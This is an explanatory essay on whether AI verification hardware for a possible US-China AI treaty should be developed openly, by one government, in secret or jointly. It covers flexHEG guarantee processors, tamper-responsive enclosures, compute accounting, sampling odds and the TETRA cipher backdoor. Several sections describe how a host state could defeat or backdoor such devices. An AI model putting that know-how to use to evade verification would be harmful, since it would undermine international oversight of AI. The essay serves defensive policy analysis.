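# Open, classified or jointly international development of AI verification hardware

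## What AI verification hardware is and who has to trust it

AI verification hardware is equipment, on or near the chips in an AI data centre, that produces evidence about what those chips are doing. It would let one state check that another is keeping to an agreement on AI without seeing the models, training data or code inside the data centre. No treaty limiting AI development exists yet, and engineers have yet to build much of the equipment, but researchers and officials already disagree about who should develop it and who should see the designs. Some would publish everything, while others would leave the work to one government, have rival governments do it together, or have each side build its own devices.

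The disagreement arises because the equipment would sit inside one state's most valuable computing facilities and report to that state's rival. The host is the state that opens its data centre to monitoring, and the inspector is the state or international body that receives the evidence. Under a treaty between the United States and China, each country would be both host and inspector.

### Why a treaty would need verification

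Suppose two powers agree that neither will train a model above a certain size until it has passed agreed safety tests. If one of them secretly goes ahead, it gets the stronger model and benefits from its rival's delay. Baker, Kulp and colleagues therefore argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that states may refuse to hold back at all unless they can check on each other. The history of arms control shows, however, that extreme shared dangers can lead even rivals to cooperate. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart likewise think goodwill is too weak a basis for an agreement when cheating brings an advantage. They also describe a case in which no treaty would be necessary, at least in the short term. The United States might keep its lead through export controls on chips and very tight security around model weights,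 the numbers that make up a trained model, and then regulate the most advanced models by domestic law alone.

Chips are the natural thing to monitor because training a leading model takes thousands of physical chips running for months, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's June 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, adds that chips are countable and that one company, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced ones.

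Some checking needs no new equipment. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately if governments granted access. Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and espionage could also help, but Baker and colleagues point out that whistleblowing depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, and that interviews depend on whether those people can lie without being caught. Inspectors cannot tell what chips are computing by looking at them, though, and letting inspectors read the code and weights would give away what the host most wants to protect. Verification hardware is meant to let them check what the chips are computing without revealing the code and weights.

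### The main kinds of device

The most direct evidence would come from the AI chip itself. Many chips already have some of the necessary features, because ordinary computer security needs them. Secure boot lets a chip start only software signed by an approved party. Confidential computing runs a program in a sealed part of the chip that even the machine's owner cannot read, and can issue a signed statement of which program ran. Servers around the world could also establish roughly where a chip is by timing its replies to their signals, since a fast reply rules out a distant chip. All of this depends on a secret key inside the chip, and anyone who extracts the key can forge the statements. The UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that today's confidential computing would withstand every state-level attacker.

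A second processor beside the AI chip reduces dependence on the chip's maker. In the flexHEG proposal, this second processor, called the guarantee processor, sits between the AI chip and the outside world and certifies what the chip does.

Chips that train a large model together constantly exchange intermediate results. A network tap copies this traffic so that someone can later compare it with what the host says it was running. Baker and colleagues list this comparison as an unsolved research problem. A simpler option is to restrict the traffic instead of recording it. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else. The slow link can carry a chatbot's answers but not the traffic needed for a training run spread over many such groups.

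Power meters give the inspector less information, but it is easier to imagine installing them. A chip draws more electricity when it works harder, so a meter that detects tampering can help show how much computing took place, but not what it was for. Scher and Thiergart think it is difficult to distinguish kinds of work by power use alone when a well-resourced state is trying to disguise them.

The remaining approach is to repeat some of the work. The host keeps a log of everything its chips have run, the inspector picks entries at random, and a small cluster of computers that both sides trust re-runs them and compares the results. If the host has falsified 1% of the entries, *n* random checks will hit at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 95% for 300 checks. The chance of catching the host is lower if re-runs fail to expose some false entries. This could happen because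 honest repetitions of an AI computation can differ slightly, and because a host might design code and data to survive partial re-running. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need to develop tests for that tactic.

Meters and re-runs together allow what the literature calls compute accounting. In a hypothetical case, 10,000 chips running for 30 days supply 7.2 million chip-hours. If the re-runs confirm a register that covers 7 million of them, 200,000 remain unexplained, which is too few for a forbidden training run if the smallest one needs 2 million. Such a run therefore did not happen on those chips, though it might have happened on others. Devices inside declared data centres do little to help find hidden ones.

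### Two parties, one device

Suppose American inspectors monitor a data centre in China with a network tap. If an American company makes the tap, everything the Chinese host wants to keep secret flows through an American device. Chinese engineers would look for a hidden transmitter and worry about subtler leaks, because even a device that reports only "pass" or "fail" could leak information by varying the timing of its reports by a few microseconds. They would want to take the tap apart or, better, make it themselves. But if a Chinese factory makes it, the Americans would worry that it might replay a recording of innocent traffic while the chips do something else. They would want a sealed case and encrypted reports, which would stop the Chinese from inspecting the tap or reading what it sends.

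Certification is the host's assurance that a device reveals nothing beyond what the parties agreed. Authentication is the inspector's assurance that the device is genuine and reports accurately. Steps that strengthen one can weaken the other. For example, giving the host more freedom to open and study a device helps the host certify it, but also helps the host learn to counterfeit it.

Signing the device's reports without encrypting them partly resolves this conflict, because the host can read every message that leaves the building and the inspector can still detect a forgery. But the host needs to know that the signature carries no hidden information, and the inspector needs to know that nobody else holds the signing key. Both assurances depend on how the device was designed and made. The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects that rivals would need to audit the hardware and software together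 before either could believe there was no backdoor, a hidden feature that gives its maker access or control the user did not agree to.

### What developers can disclose or withhold

A hardware developer can publish or withhold at least six things separately, but arguments about "open" and "secret" hardware often treat a design as one object.

| Item | What the other side gains by seeing it | What remains in doubt or at risk |
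|---|---|---|
| Specification | What the device should measure and report | Whether the finished device follows it |
| Source code | How the software and the chip's logic work in detail | Whether the unit in the rack runs that code |
| Chip layout | The pattern of transistors and wires, for comparison with a scan of a finished chip | The designer's trade secrets |
| Manufacturing records | Who made, tested and transported each unit | Whether the records are true |
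| Cryptographic keys | With the public key, the means to check a signature | With the secret key, the means to forge one |
| Known weaknesses | A realistic idea of how far to rely on the device | Every unit in service, until someone repairs the flaw |

Hardly anyone proposes publishing the secret keys, even in the most open projects. The serious disputes are about whether to publish the hardware's layout, which may belong to a company, and its weaknesses, which both attackers and defenders want to know.

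### The paths of development

Open development means publishing designs, source code and test results so that anyone, including a rival state, can examine them. In classified development, a government legally restricts the design, or what is known of its weaknesses, to people with a security clearance. These terms describe who may see the work, while "government-led" and "joint" describe who does it. A project is government-led if one government funds and steers it, whether or not it classifies the results. It is joint if rival states share the work of specifying, designing, building or testing the device. If each side builds its own devices, the rivals may share at most an understanding of what the devices have to prove.

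The terms describe different aspects of a project, so one project can fit several of them. Baker and colleagues want thoroughly vetted, open-source designs for the security features of AI chips and suggest DARPA, the US military's research agency, as one possible funder, which would make the work both open and government-led. The UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions neutral data centres that the parties would build and guard together, which they could do while keeping the plans from everyone else. Some devices would be too mixed to call simply open or closed. For example, two governments could negotiate a device's specification and publish its source code, while each country manufactures its own units and the two tell only each other about newly found flaws until engineers have fixed them.

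### Where things stand in late 2026

No mature system exists. Baker and colleagues judged in 2025 that a determined state could probably get around both the on-chip and the external devices until research had advanced substantially. Estimates of how long that might take vary widely. Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version of flexHEG in under two years, but they expected most of the approaches they surveyed to need years of research. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports expert views ranging from production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars to impossibility. Given this disagreement, nobody can yet say which development path will work. Much still had to be built in August 2026, when the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, called for hardware test facilities, prize competitions and a fully verifiable data centre, all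 under a proposed US consortium.

Demand for verification tools has grown faster than their development. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, meaning AI systems that do the work of building their successors. The signatories, more than 1,200 within a day and over 1,300 by IFP's later count, include Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to experts cited in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), the tools appeal to companies because none can credibly slow down alone, so they want someone to verify that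 a slowdown is really happening and applies to all. The signatories want an international effort but addressed their request to the US government, and they did not specify whether China would help build the tools or only be asked to accept them.

American and Chinese officials are talking about AI. CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a Chinese state television report, describes a first government meeting in Geneva in May 2024 and a new agreement in principle when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. In September, days before President Xi's return visit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the negotiators left chip export controls out of those talks. Xi's visit produced a standing AI dialogue, with its next exchange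 due in November, and a channel for incidents. The official list of results, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes both but not verification hardware.

The two governments also want different things from the dialogue. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that the talks must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The Chinese state-linked commentary account 玉渊谭天 expected the November round to cover common grades of risk, rules for reporting incidents and a larger role for other countries (*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, "What the November China-US AI dialogue will discuss"). In a speech on 10 November, Bessent's own list included methods for testing advanced models before release and ways of keeping human judgment in command (The Straits Times,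 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). Common definitions and test methods would help prepare for a treaty, since inspectors cannot check a rule that the parties understand differently. IFP wants to go further and use the dialogue to prepare verification measures with China.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed not to start any major military operation without human involvement. Neither side has explained how that would work in practice (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). So far it is only a promise, and verification would have to back it. In the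 same week, the US Commerce Department tightened Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a column published on 24 November, still said the next round of the US-China AI dialogue was scheduled for that month. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that the two presidents are next due to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

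## The case for publishing the designs

The most direct way to answer a rival's suspicion of a device is to let the rival study its design. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes publishing the design for everyone. It is the first of three reports on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) commissioned. Together, the three reports make the fullest case for open development. According to the first, if all parties are to trust the devices, they have to be fully open source and auditable, and resist tampering even by a state.

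Ideally, a neutral body would examine everything in the data centre and tell the other side only whether the host had kept to the agreement. Petrie and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to find or create a body that all the major powers would trust with such access, so they propose using a device instead. A device can also reveal less than human inspectors, who remember what they see. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points out that programmers can write code that keeps and sends nothing beyond the agreed result, and that all the parties can inspect this code "down to the byte". Only a state that can read the code gets this benefit. A state that cannot read it has to trust whoever built the device, so it still needs a neutral party.

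### How the device works and what a rival would need to see

In the flexHEG design, the AI chip and its memory sit in a sealed enclosure with the guarantee processor. The second report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), describes two main kinds of enclosure. A tamper-evident enclosure shows afterwards that someone has opened it, which is enough if inspectors only want to verify past use. A tamper-responsive enclosure has sensors that react at once. For example, a fine conducting mesh in the wall changes electrical resistance when a drill cuts it. The inspector's side would want to know where the mesh runs, what the sensors might miss and how heat leaves the enclosure, since a leading chip gives off up to 1,200 watts.

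Makers of secure hardware do not usually publish how it resists tampering. Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a standard for cryptographic equipment. All came from IBM or Private Machines, and there was little public information on their tamper resistance. They attribute this to a habit of secrecy in hardware security, where attackers have more of an advantage than in cryptography. People disagree about how much that secrecy protects, but open development would give it up for the component whose security is hardest to prove. David "davidad" Dalrymple, who originated the flexHEG concept and co-wrote the first report, said in the talk *flexHEG* that software without exploitable bugs is clearly possible, but he was less sure that anyone could secure hardware against physical and electromagnetic attack.

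In one version that Petrie and Aarne consider promising, all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can then monitor the chip's work without anyone having to understand or trust the chip's own circuits. This makes openness much easier to ask for, because chip companies are unlikely to publish the layout of their best products. The guarantee processor can be smaller, simpler and slower, and its designers could publish its design without revealing the AI chip's trade secrets. It cannot be too simple, because it may have to repeat some of the AI chip's calculations. Petrie and Aarne would like it to keep up with one of the 192 processing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip. To check the processor, a rival would need its circuit design, its firmware (the low-level software that runs on it), and randomly chosen finished processors to scan and compare with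 the published design. The check would work only if such a comparison can expose a hidden change.

The processor turns what it observes into signed claims. For example, if a treaty limits the operations used to train a model, each guarantee processor logs the operations on its own AI chip and attaches the log to any data it sends to another. The logs have to list each chip's operations separately. If chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back, a single running total would count A's work twice and reach 5,000 instead of 3,000. At the end, the processor can sign a claim that the total was below the limit without revealing the total.

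Both the host and the inspector would need to see the code that does this, the host for certification and the inspector for authentication. They would also need to know which signing keys belong to genuine devices. Petrie and Aarne suggest that every party monitoring the factory publish its own list of the devices' public keys, so that anyone can compare the lists.

Some information would stay secret even if the designs were published. Harack notes that the inspector may want to hide the content of a test because it contains dangerous knowledge, as a test about biological weapons might, or because the host could prepare a model to pass it. Davidad also allows for confidential evaluation data within otherwise public rules.

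When the sensors detect tampering, the device erases its secrets, including the private key that signs the claims, so it can no longer produce a valid claim. Designers could add a harsher response that ruins the AI chip by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses on it. A host would worry that a foreign government could trigger this across a whole data centre. Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper response entirely separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely, but the host would need the wiring plans to confirm that. Davidad makes it a general condition that the owner can be sure there is no secret way to shut the machines down.

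Finally, the rules will change, so the firmware has to accept updates. The guarantee processor installs an update only if enough of the states on its list have signed it, say four out of five. Under some agreements, the chips themselves would block forbidden work. In the third report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that for these agreements every major state or bloc on the list sign each new set of rules. The rules would expire after a period such as three months, and a majority could extend them if the signers failed to agree on new ones. A host would want to read the update code and the list of signers, and to read every update before installing it.

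Reading the designs would not remove the danger of requiring states to sign changes to the devices. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that secretly finds a flaw affecting a very large number of devices, then refuses to sign any changes so that it alone can escape the rules. They think this possibility could make such agreements unacceptable to many key states. They expect agreements to be more stable if the devices only report and don't block anything, because a state that detects cheating can respond at once by leaving.

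### Showing the rival or showing everyone

These arguments support showing the design to the rival, but not yet to the whole world, since two governments could in principle exchange the plans privately. Aarne and Petrie address this when they discuss how to supervise the factories. They argue that keeping the supervision secret for physical security would mostly shut out independent reviewers, because the main attackers are the participating states, which will know how the supervision works from taking part in it. This is convincing for those states, but less so for criminals and other outsiders who want to steal a model, since they would not otherwise have the plans.

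Independent reviewers matter because commercial security chips get less scrutiny than buyers might think. According to Aarne and Petrie, companies rush new chips to market and compromise on security testing, while their customers are poorly equipped to judge the result. Aarne and Petrie expect an unhurried, open process with expert review to produce significantly more secure chips. Publication would also help countries that were excluded from the development but had to live under the agreement.

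Even a published design can hide a weakness. Aarne and Petrie cite the suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened Dual_EC_DRBG, a published American standard for generating random numbers. They therefore want the designers to justify each choice over the alternatives, as well as publish the design, so that reviewers can look for choices that make sense only if someone wanted a backdoor.

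Publishing the designs would not replace inspection either. Dalrymple originally envisioned devices so reliable that no authority would need to know who owned a chip or where it was. Petrie and colleagues concluded that nobody could justify that much trust in a technology before it had been widely used. Early devices would probably need occasional physical inspections, and inspectors would need a register of the chips' owners and locations.

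### From commercial chips to an approved design

Petrie and colleagues describe a path that does not require rival governments to agree to anything at the start. Companies would build the security features because AI developers want to protect model weights from theft and exporters have to show that they comply with US export controls. Early versions could combine existing confidential computing with a modified network card serving as the guarantee processor, and rely on locks, seals and cameras for much of their physical protection. Governments might then require such systems in some data centres, particularly those abroad that run export-controlled models.

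Rival governments would join later, perhaps after a serious AI incident. They would rely on the installed systems as a stopgap, although no international body had supervised their production. The makers would then share design documents and source code, and go through each design decision with experts from the other side. Reviewers would investigate any choice that nobody could justify. They would also take apart sample components, destroying them, to check that they matched the documents. The parties would use what they learned to draft an internationally approved design and have it made in separate, supervised facilities.

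Under the supervision Aarne and Petrie describe, each major bloc might keep a representative on site at all times, production machines could need an overseer's permission to make any other design, and someone other than the manufacturer would test every guarantee processor. Inspectors would test perhaps one finished device in 1,000 much more thoroughly and take detailed images of at least some of the chips. If a cheat slips *n* altered devices into production, the chance that this sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 63% for 1,000 devices but only 1% for ten. Sampling would therefore be useful against a state that has to alter many chips to train a forbidden model, but it would do little to stop someone from stealing a model, which Aarne and Petrie think might take only one compromised device.

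On this path the rival sees the design late, after companies have built the device, sold it and probably installed it in large numbers. The delay has advantages, since years of commercial use would expose faults and engineers could start work before there was a treaty. But by then the hardware is slow to change. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it could take one to four years to build changes into all the leading AI chips, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before the older chips stopped mattering for the most advanced work. If Chinese reviewers objected to something in the circuits, fixing it could therefore take roughly four to eight years, unless engineers could add the fix to existing machines. Control over the rules could change much faster. Davidad wants the group of signers to be able to change its own membership, so that one government could start the system and later share control of it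 without new hardware.

The problem is also political, because Chinese reviewers would be examining a device that their engineers did not help design and that companies had developed partly to satisfy US export controls. Governments would be alarmed and have little time for a careful review. Aarne and Petrie concede that sufficiently suspicious states may reject any existing design, however thorough the review, and insist on a new one.

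Some of this is avoidable. Petrie and colleagues also recommend that early research include an open-source guarantee processor, perhaps based on OpenTitan or Caliptra, two existing open designs for security chips. If engineers began with this processor, a rival could study the most important component years before any treaty talks, even if the enclosure and the commercial parts came later. But companies following their own interests might not begin with it, which is an argument for public money.

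### A publicly funded programme

In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple call for a publicly backed research programme that would work in the open from the start. They think around $30 million over three years would be enough to produce a mature prototype, which industry could then develop into products that follow open specifications. The programme could have separate teams competing on different approaches, as in DARPA's programmes, or it could be a focused research organisation, usually a non-profit with a single integrated team pursuing one technical goal. They do not want the work scattered across academic grants, which they expect would be slow and too far removed from the most advanced hardware. They also doubt that the market would deliver in time, because no company has the right combination of skills, resources and incentives.

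The essay bases its case for openness on decades of experience in cybersecurity, summed up as "building securely means building openly". It argues that openness lets more people understand, contribute to and test the work and, most importantly, come to trust it. The essay presents the technology mainly as a way to spread AI and export chips widely without losing control of how people use them. This may make the programme easier to fund, since it would be worthwhile even if no treaty followed. It also means a rival could read the results without having had any say in what the device was for.

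The budget is within the $10 million to $100 million range that Petrie and Aarne give for a major outside effort. Their estimates for the four main parts of the work total roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining the parts into one system. If that goes smoothly, they think deployment could follow within two to four years. Earlier hopes were too optimistic. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (August 2024) predicted that a concentrated effort could demonstrate convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) still listed flexHEG among the mechanisms that require research and development.

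### Who reads the designs and who maintains them

Publishing a design does not guarantee that anyone competent will read it, so Aarne and Petrie propose rewards for finding bugs, a programme that gives security researchers randomly chosen devices to attack, and authorised attempts by specialist groups, including intelligence agencies, to compromise the production process. Petrie and colleagues also expect AI systems to help. They suggest having AI write the software that checks claims about a chip's work, and using at least as much computing power to have other AI systems look for faults in that software.

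A rival state has a much stronger motive to read the design than most users of open software have to read its code. But it has less reason to report any flaws it finds, because a secret flaw could let it cheat later, and a bug bounty is unlikely to change that. A state that helps with the design could even plant a flaw, such as an enclosure vulnerable to one particular kind of laser attack. Petrie and Aarne admit that it may be very hard to guard against this with confidence. Reviewers with no stake in the treaty are therefore especially valuable, but a private exchange between two governments would exclude them. Other researchers would rather avoid a shared trusted processor. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes how to monitor the link between a data centre's clusters and the outside world without one.

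Someone also has to maintain the design for as long as the treaty lasts. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that open projects of this kind usually have limited resources, but reply that governments and philanthropists could easily provide more. OpenTitan lends their view some support. lowRISC, the non-profit company that hosts the project, announced in *OpenTitan Earl Grey 2 to support CHERI and PQC* that the first version of OpenTitan's stand-alone security chip is already in mass production and that work on the next is due to continue in the open until mid-2027. But a device that existed only to verify a treaty might lack the commercial market that OpenTitan has.

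Ammann and Dalrymple answer that industry would take over. This is plausible if verification is also commercially useful, for instance to prove to customers that they are getting the model they paid for. If it is not, governments would have to keep paying for repairs and updates long after the initial $30 million ran out.

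## The case for government-led or classified development

A government that pays for verification hardware may also want to run the work and keep the results to itself, but the arguments for these two choices differ. It might lead the work because nobody else could do it quickly or thoroughly enough. It might classify the designs, or what its experts know about their weaknesses, because it thinks secrecy would make the devices harder to defeat.

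### Why one government might lead

The most detailed plan for government leadership is IFP's, published in August 2026. IFP says that, even on an optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification, and that no organisation is responsible for having the technology ready if governments suddenly need it. IFP would give this job to a new AI Verification Consortium, led jointly by industry and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's institute for AI testing and standards. The consortium would decide what the devices have to prove and by when, fund engineering teams through grants, and advise diplomats on what an agreement could check.

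IFP expects government involvement in such a consortium to be crucial, although philanthropists could set one up without the government. Rival AI companies may not collaborate closely unless the government brings them together, and the government can tell engineers what an international agreement would need to verify. IFP also thinks that involving the government from the start would build confidence that the technology is viable.

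Researchers have trouble getting hardware to experiment on. A single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a full rack more than $3 million, so few teams can afford to break one. The consortium would ask companies to donate equipment for shared test facilities, where government, industry and non-profit teams could build devices, tamper with them and destroy them.

It would also offer small prizes for solving well-defined problems, such as working out from power and temperature readings whether a data centre is training a model, even when its operator tries to disguise the work. IFP cites ZPrize as a precedent, an industry-funded competition that paid out over $4 million for faster cryptographic proofs and made every entry open source. A larger contest would give each team its own small cluster of AI chips. The teams would make mock agreements, for example not to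 train new models, and then win money for cheating without getting caught or for proving that another team had cheated.

IFP admits that no contest will produce attacks as strong as those a leading state would mount against a real treaty. It therefore wants US intelligence agencies to look for ways around the verification methods in a pilot data centre. The consortium would build the data centre to show that all the parts work together at a reasonable cost. Alongside the consortium, DARPA would fund complete prototypes, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) would fund the underlying science. IFP argues that most of this technology is too far from the market for companies to develop alone.

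The precedent for DARPA's part is Project Vela, which the agency ran in the 1960s to check that the Soviet Union was complying with a partial ban on nuclear tests. Vela shows that one government can successfully lead the development of verification technology. But AI verification hardware would need the host's consent, whereas Vela's detectors were designed to pick up explosions from outside the Soviet Union, so Moscow never had to install an American device in its facilities.

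IFP acknowledges in a note that US government involvement might reduce foreign governments' confidence in the technology, and that ideally those governments would take part in the research or at least be able to see it. But IFP thinks the technology is so urgent that setting up the programme quickly probably matters more than international buy-in.

Whether the United States should start without China depends on what the programme would produce in its first few years. If it mainly produces test facilities, measurements and failed prototypes, the United States loses little by starting alone, because Chinese engineers could repeat the tests later. But circuits inside commercial chips take years to replace, so a quick start could leave the world with hardware that China rejects. The programme could avoid this by developing prototypes quickly and showing China the circuits before companies mass-produce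 them.

The role of the intelligence agencies is more awkward. IFP has good reasons to involve them, since they know how states attack hardware and might find hidden data centres. But IFP also wants the NSA, CIA and FBI to gather intelligence on Chinese AI executives, researchers and chip companies, under a classified White House memorandum. Chinese officials can read IFP's plan, so they would know that the agencies testing the hardware were also spying on China's AI industry. They might suspect the agencies of finding flaws and concealing the most useful ones.

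IFP wants the American and Chinese governments to use their AI dialogue to discuss which technologies they would use, so that each can plan its own development accordingly. It does not seem to expect China simply to accept American devices. If China built its own, distrust of the American programme would matter less, although each side would still have to believe the other's results.

A government can also lead by having a company do the work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers what the US government should do if it takes direct control of developing AI that matches humans at all cognitive tasks, but does not argue for taking control. It recommends a verification project at a Department of Energy laboratory, possibly Sandia, which already works on remote sensing and verification. The government would give Nvidia a defence contract to help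 design verification mechanisms for AI chips, and could use the Defense Production Act to make the company prioritise this work.

Having an American chip company such as Nvidia design the device under a US defence contract, possibly under legal compulsion, would bring in the engineers who know the chips best and might save years. But a Chinese host might distrust a device designed this way. Publishing the design would help, though Nvidia would have less reason to object to publication if the mechanism were in a separate guarantee processor than if it were part of the AI chip.

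Hastings-Woodhouse wants the verification project to be less secret than the rest of the government's AI work. The verification team would be separate from the main project and need less strict security clearances, because verification technology is less sensitive than powerful AI models. Looser clearances would also make it easier to work with other countries.

### What secrecy might protect

Neither IFP nor Hastings-Woodhouse argues for classifying verification hardware, and Baker et al. and Petrie et al. want open designs. Officials who favour classification may see no reason to publish their arguments, but one can build a serious case for it from what engineers and reporters have written about attacks by states.

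Scher and Thiergart assume that attempts to defeat verification will come from well-resourced states. Intelligence agencies know attacks that outside researchers do not. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes the NSA as the only US federal agency with the skills and staff to attack-test the leading AI models, and reports that some of its best tools have long been highly classified. If the NSA tried its best methods on a verification device and the consortium published the results, readers would learn how the NSA breaks into other equipment. The agency would probably be more willing to help if only cleared people saw the results, so an open project might get a weaker test or none at all.

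Secrecy might also stop attackers from practising. If a device's enclosure responds to tampering by destroying the chip or its keys, an attacker gets only one attempt at that device. Suppose a host has to open 100 such devices without setting off an alarm. If each attempt independently has a 90% chance of success, the chance of opening all 100 is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. If practice on copies raises the success rate to 99.9%, the chance of opening all 100 rises to about 90%. Published plans would let the host build as many practice copies as it wanted before tampering with a device that the inspector relied on.

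Finally, a list of unfixed weaknesses is useful to a cheater. Engineers can often fix software within days, but fixing a hardware flaw may require replacing the hardware, and a state that read about the flaw could exploit it until then.

These arguments support different amounts of secrecy. To protect the NSA's methods, a government would only have to classify the test reports, not the design. The agency could attack an open design and tell the engineers only which part to strengthen. Some information would still get out, because a thicker wall on one side of an enclosure suggests how the testers got in. A rival also could not tell whether the agency had reported every flaw it found. It could not tell with a classified design either, and it would be less able to look for unreported flaws itself.

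A secret design is meant to keep attackers from practising on copies of the device, but secrecy conflicts with the host's need for certification. Unless the two sides found another way to reassure it, a host would want to take some devices apart before allowing the rest into its data centres. It could then copy what it found and practise attacks on the copies. Secrecy would therefore do more to stop criminals and other countries than to stop the host, which has the best access to the devices and the strongest motive to cheat.

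### Kerckhoffs's principle and where it fits badly

Cryptographers have long distrusted secret designs. Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key. A key is a number, so its owner can choose it at random, give every device a different one and replace it if someone steals it. A design is much harder to keep secret because many people have to know it and every device contains it. Once it leaks, the maker may have to replace every device.

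The principle also lets people calculate how secure a cipher is. An 80-bit key has 2⁸⁰ possible values, or about 1.2 million billion billion. If the best attack is to try every key, a computer that tests 100 million keys per second would take around 380 million years to finish. This stays true when the attacker has read the whole design, so the designers gain little by hiding it. Publishing it lets other people look for a faster attack.

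Verification hardware depends on this kind of cryptography to sign its reports, but the principle applies less well to the physical protection around the key. The strength of a conducting mesh depends on the attacker's skill, tools and time rather than on a secret number the attacker must guess, and nobody can calculate how long it would take to drill past it. Knowing where the wires run and what the sensors miss makes the attack easier.

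Designers might narrow this gap by making each enclosure different. They could publish how the factory makes the mesh but randomly vary the path of the wires in each device, so that the path works somewhat like a key. An attacker who had practised on one device would then know less about the next. This would not help if every device shared some other weakness, such as a sensor that reacts too slowly. Even so, designers should probably first try to put the secret into something they can vary, and hide the whole design only if that fails.

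### The secret ciphers in police radios

TETRA, a radio system whose users include police, armed forces, railways and power companies, illustrates the risk of keeping a cipher secret. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) standardised it in 1995. ETSI published the standard but showed the ciphers only to radio makers and others who signed non-disclosure agreements. More than 100 countries use TETRA, according to Midnight Blue, the Dutch security company that later exposed its flaws.

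Three Midnight Blue researchers got hold of the ciphers anyway. Schneier recounts in *Backdoor in TETRA Police Radios* that they bought a radio on eBay and used a flaw in one of its interfaces to reach the part that does the encryption. They found that one cipher, TEA1, contained a step that cut its supposedly 80-bit key to 32 bits. A 32-bit key has about 4.3 billion possible values, which a computer testing 100 million per second could try in 43 seconds. The researchers announced the flaws in July 2023 and called the shortened key a backdoor.

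In *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, Zetter asked Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs the responsible ETSI group, to explain the weakness. Murgatroyd would not call it a backdoor. He said that export rules had made the shorter key necessary and that 32 bits had probably been enough 25 years earlier. Midnight Blue countered such claims by running the attack on a laptop from 1998.

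The secrecy mainly misled the people who relied on the radios. Manufacturers knew about the shortened key. Crypto Museum reports that one of the cipher's developers said anyone could see it clearly in the code, but only some people had access to the code. Hackaday's *Did TETRA have a backdoor hidden in encrypted police and military radios* (2023) cites a leaked diplomatic cable about Italian TETRA exports to Iran, which suggests that some officials knew by 2006 that the encryption was weaker than 40 bits. Companies running pipelines and railways could still believe they had 80-bit protection. Midnight Blue has no hard evidence that anyone exploited the weakness, but notes that exploitation would be impossible to detect.

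Governments seem to have known about a weakness in TETRA long before outside researchers published it, which supports part of the case for secrecy. But that knowledge did not protect most users, because the people who had it did not share it. The same could happen with a verification device if the government that developed it also benefited from its flaws.

Openness might not have solved everything. Midnight Blue found five flaws, and Murgatroyd says that all of them except TEA1's short key were in the protocol, which was public, but Midnight Blue traces one of the others to the authentication algorithm, which ETSI also kept secret. A critical flaw in how the radios use the network's time affected every TETRA network, whichever cipher it used, and that part of the standard had been public for more than 20 years. Midnight Blue blames the secret ciphers for the lack of thorough public research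 on TETRA as a whole, which may be why nobody reported the flaw earlier.

A disagreement over another cipher, TEA3, is closer to what would happen between treaty partners. The researchers noticed a suspicious component in it but did not feel qualified to judge it. Murgatroyd asked British government cryptographers, who said it was not a weakness but gave no details. Zetter replied that of course they would say that. Gregor Leander, a cryptographer at Ruhr University Bochum, then examined the component and thought it very poorly designed, but could not find a way to exploit it. His conclusion was much the same as the British government's, but more convincing because he was outside government and could discuss the details. A Chinese host would have even less reason than Zetter to accept an uncheckable assurance from an American or British agency.

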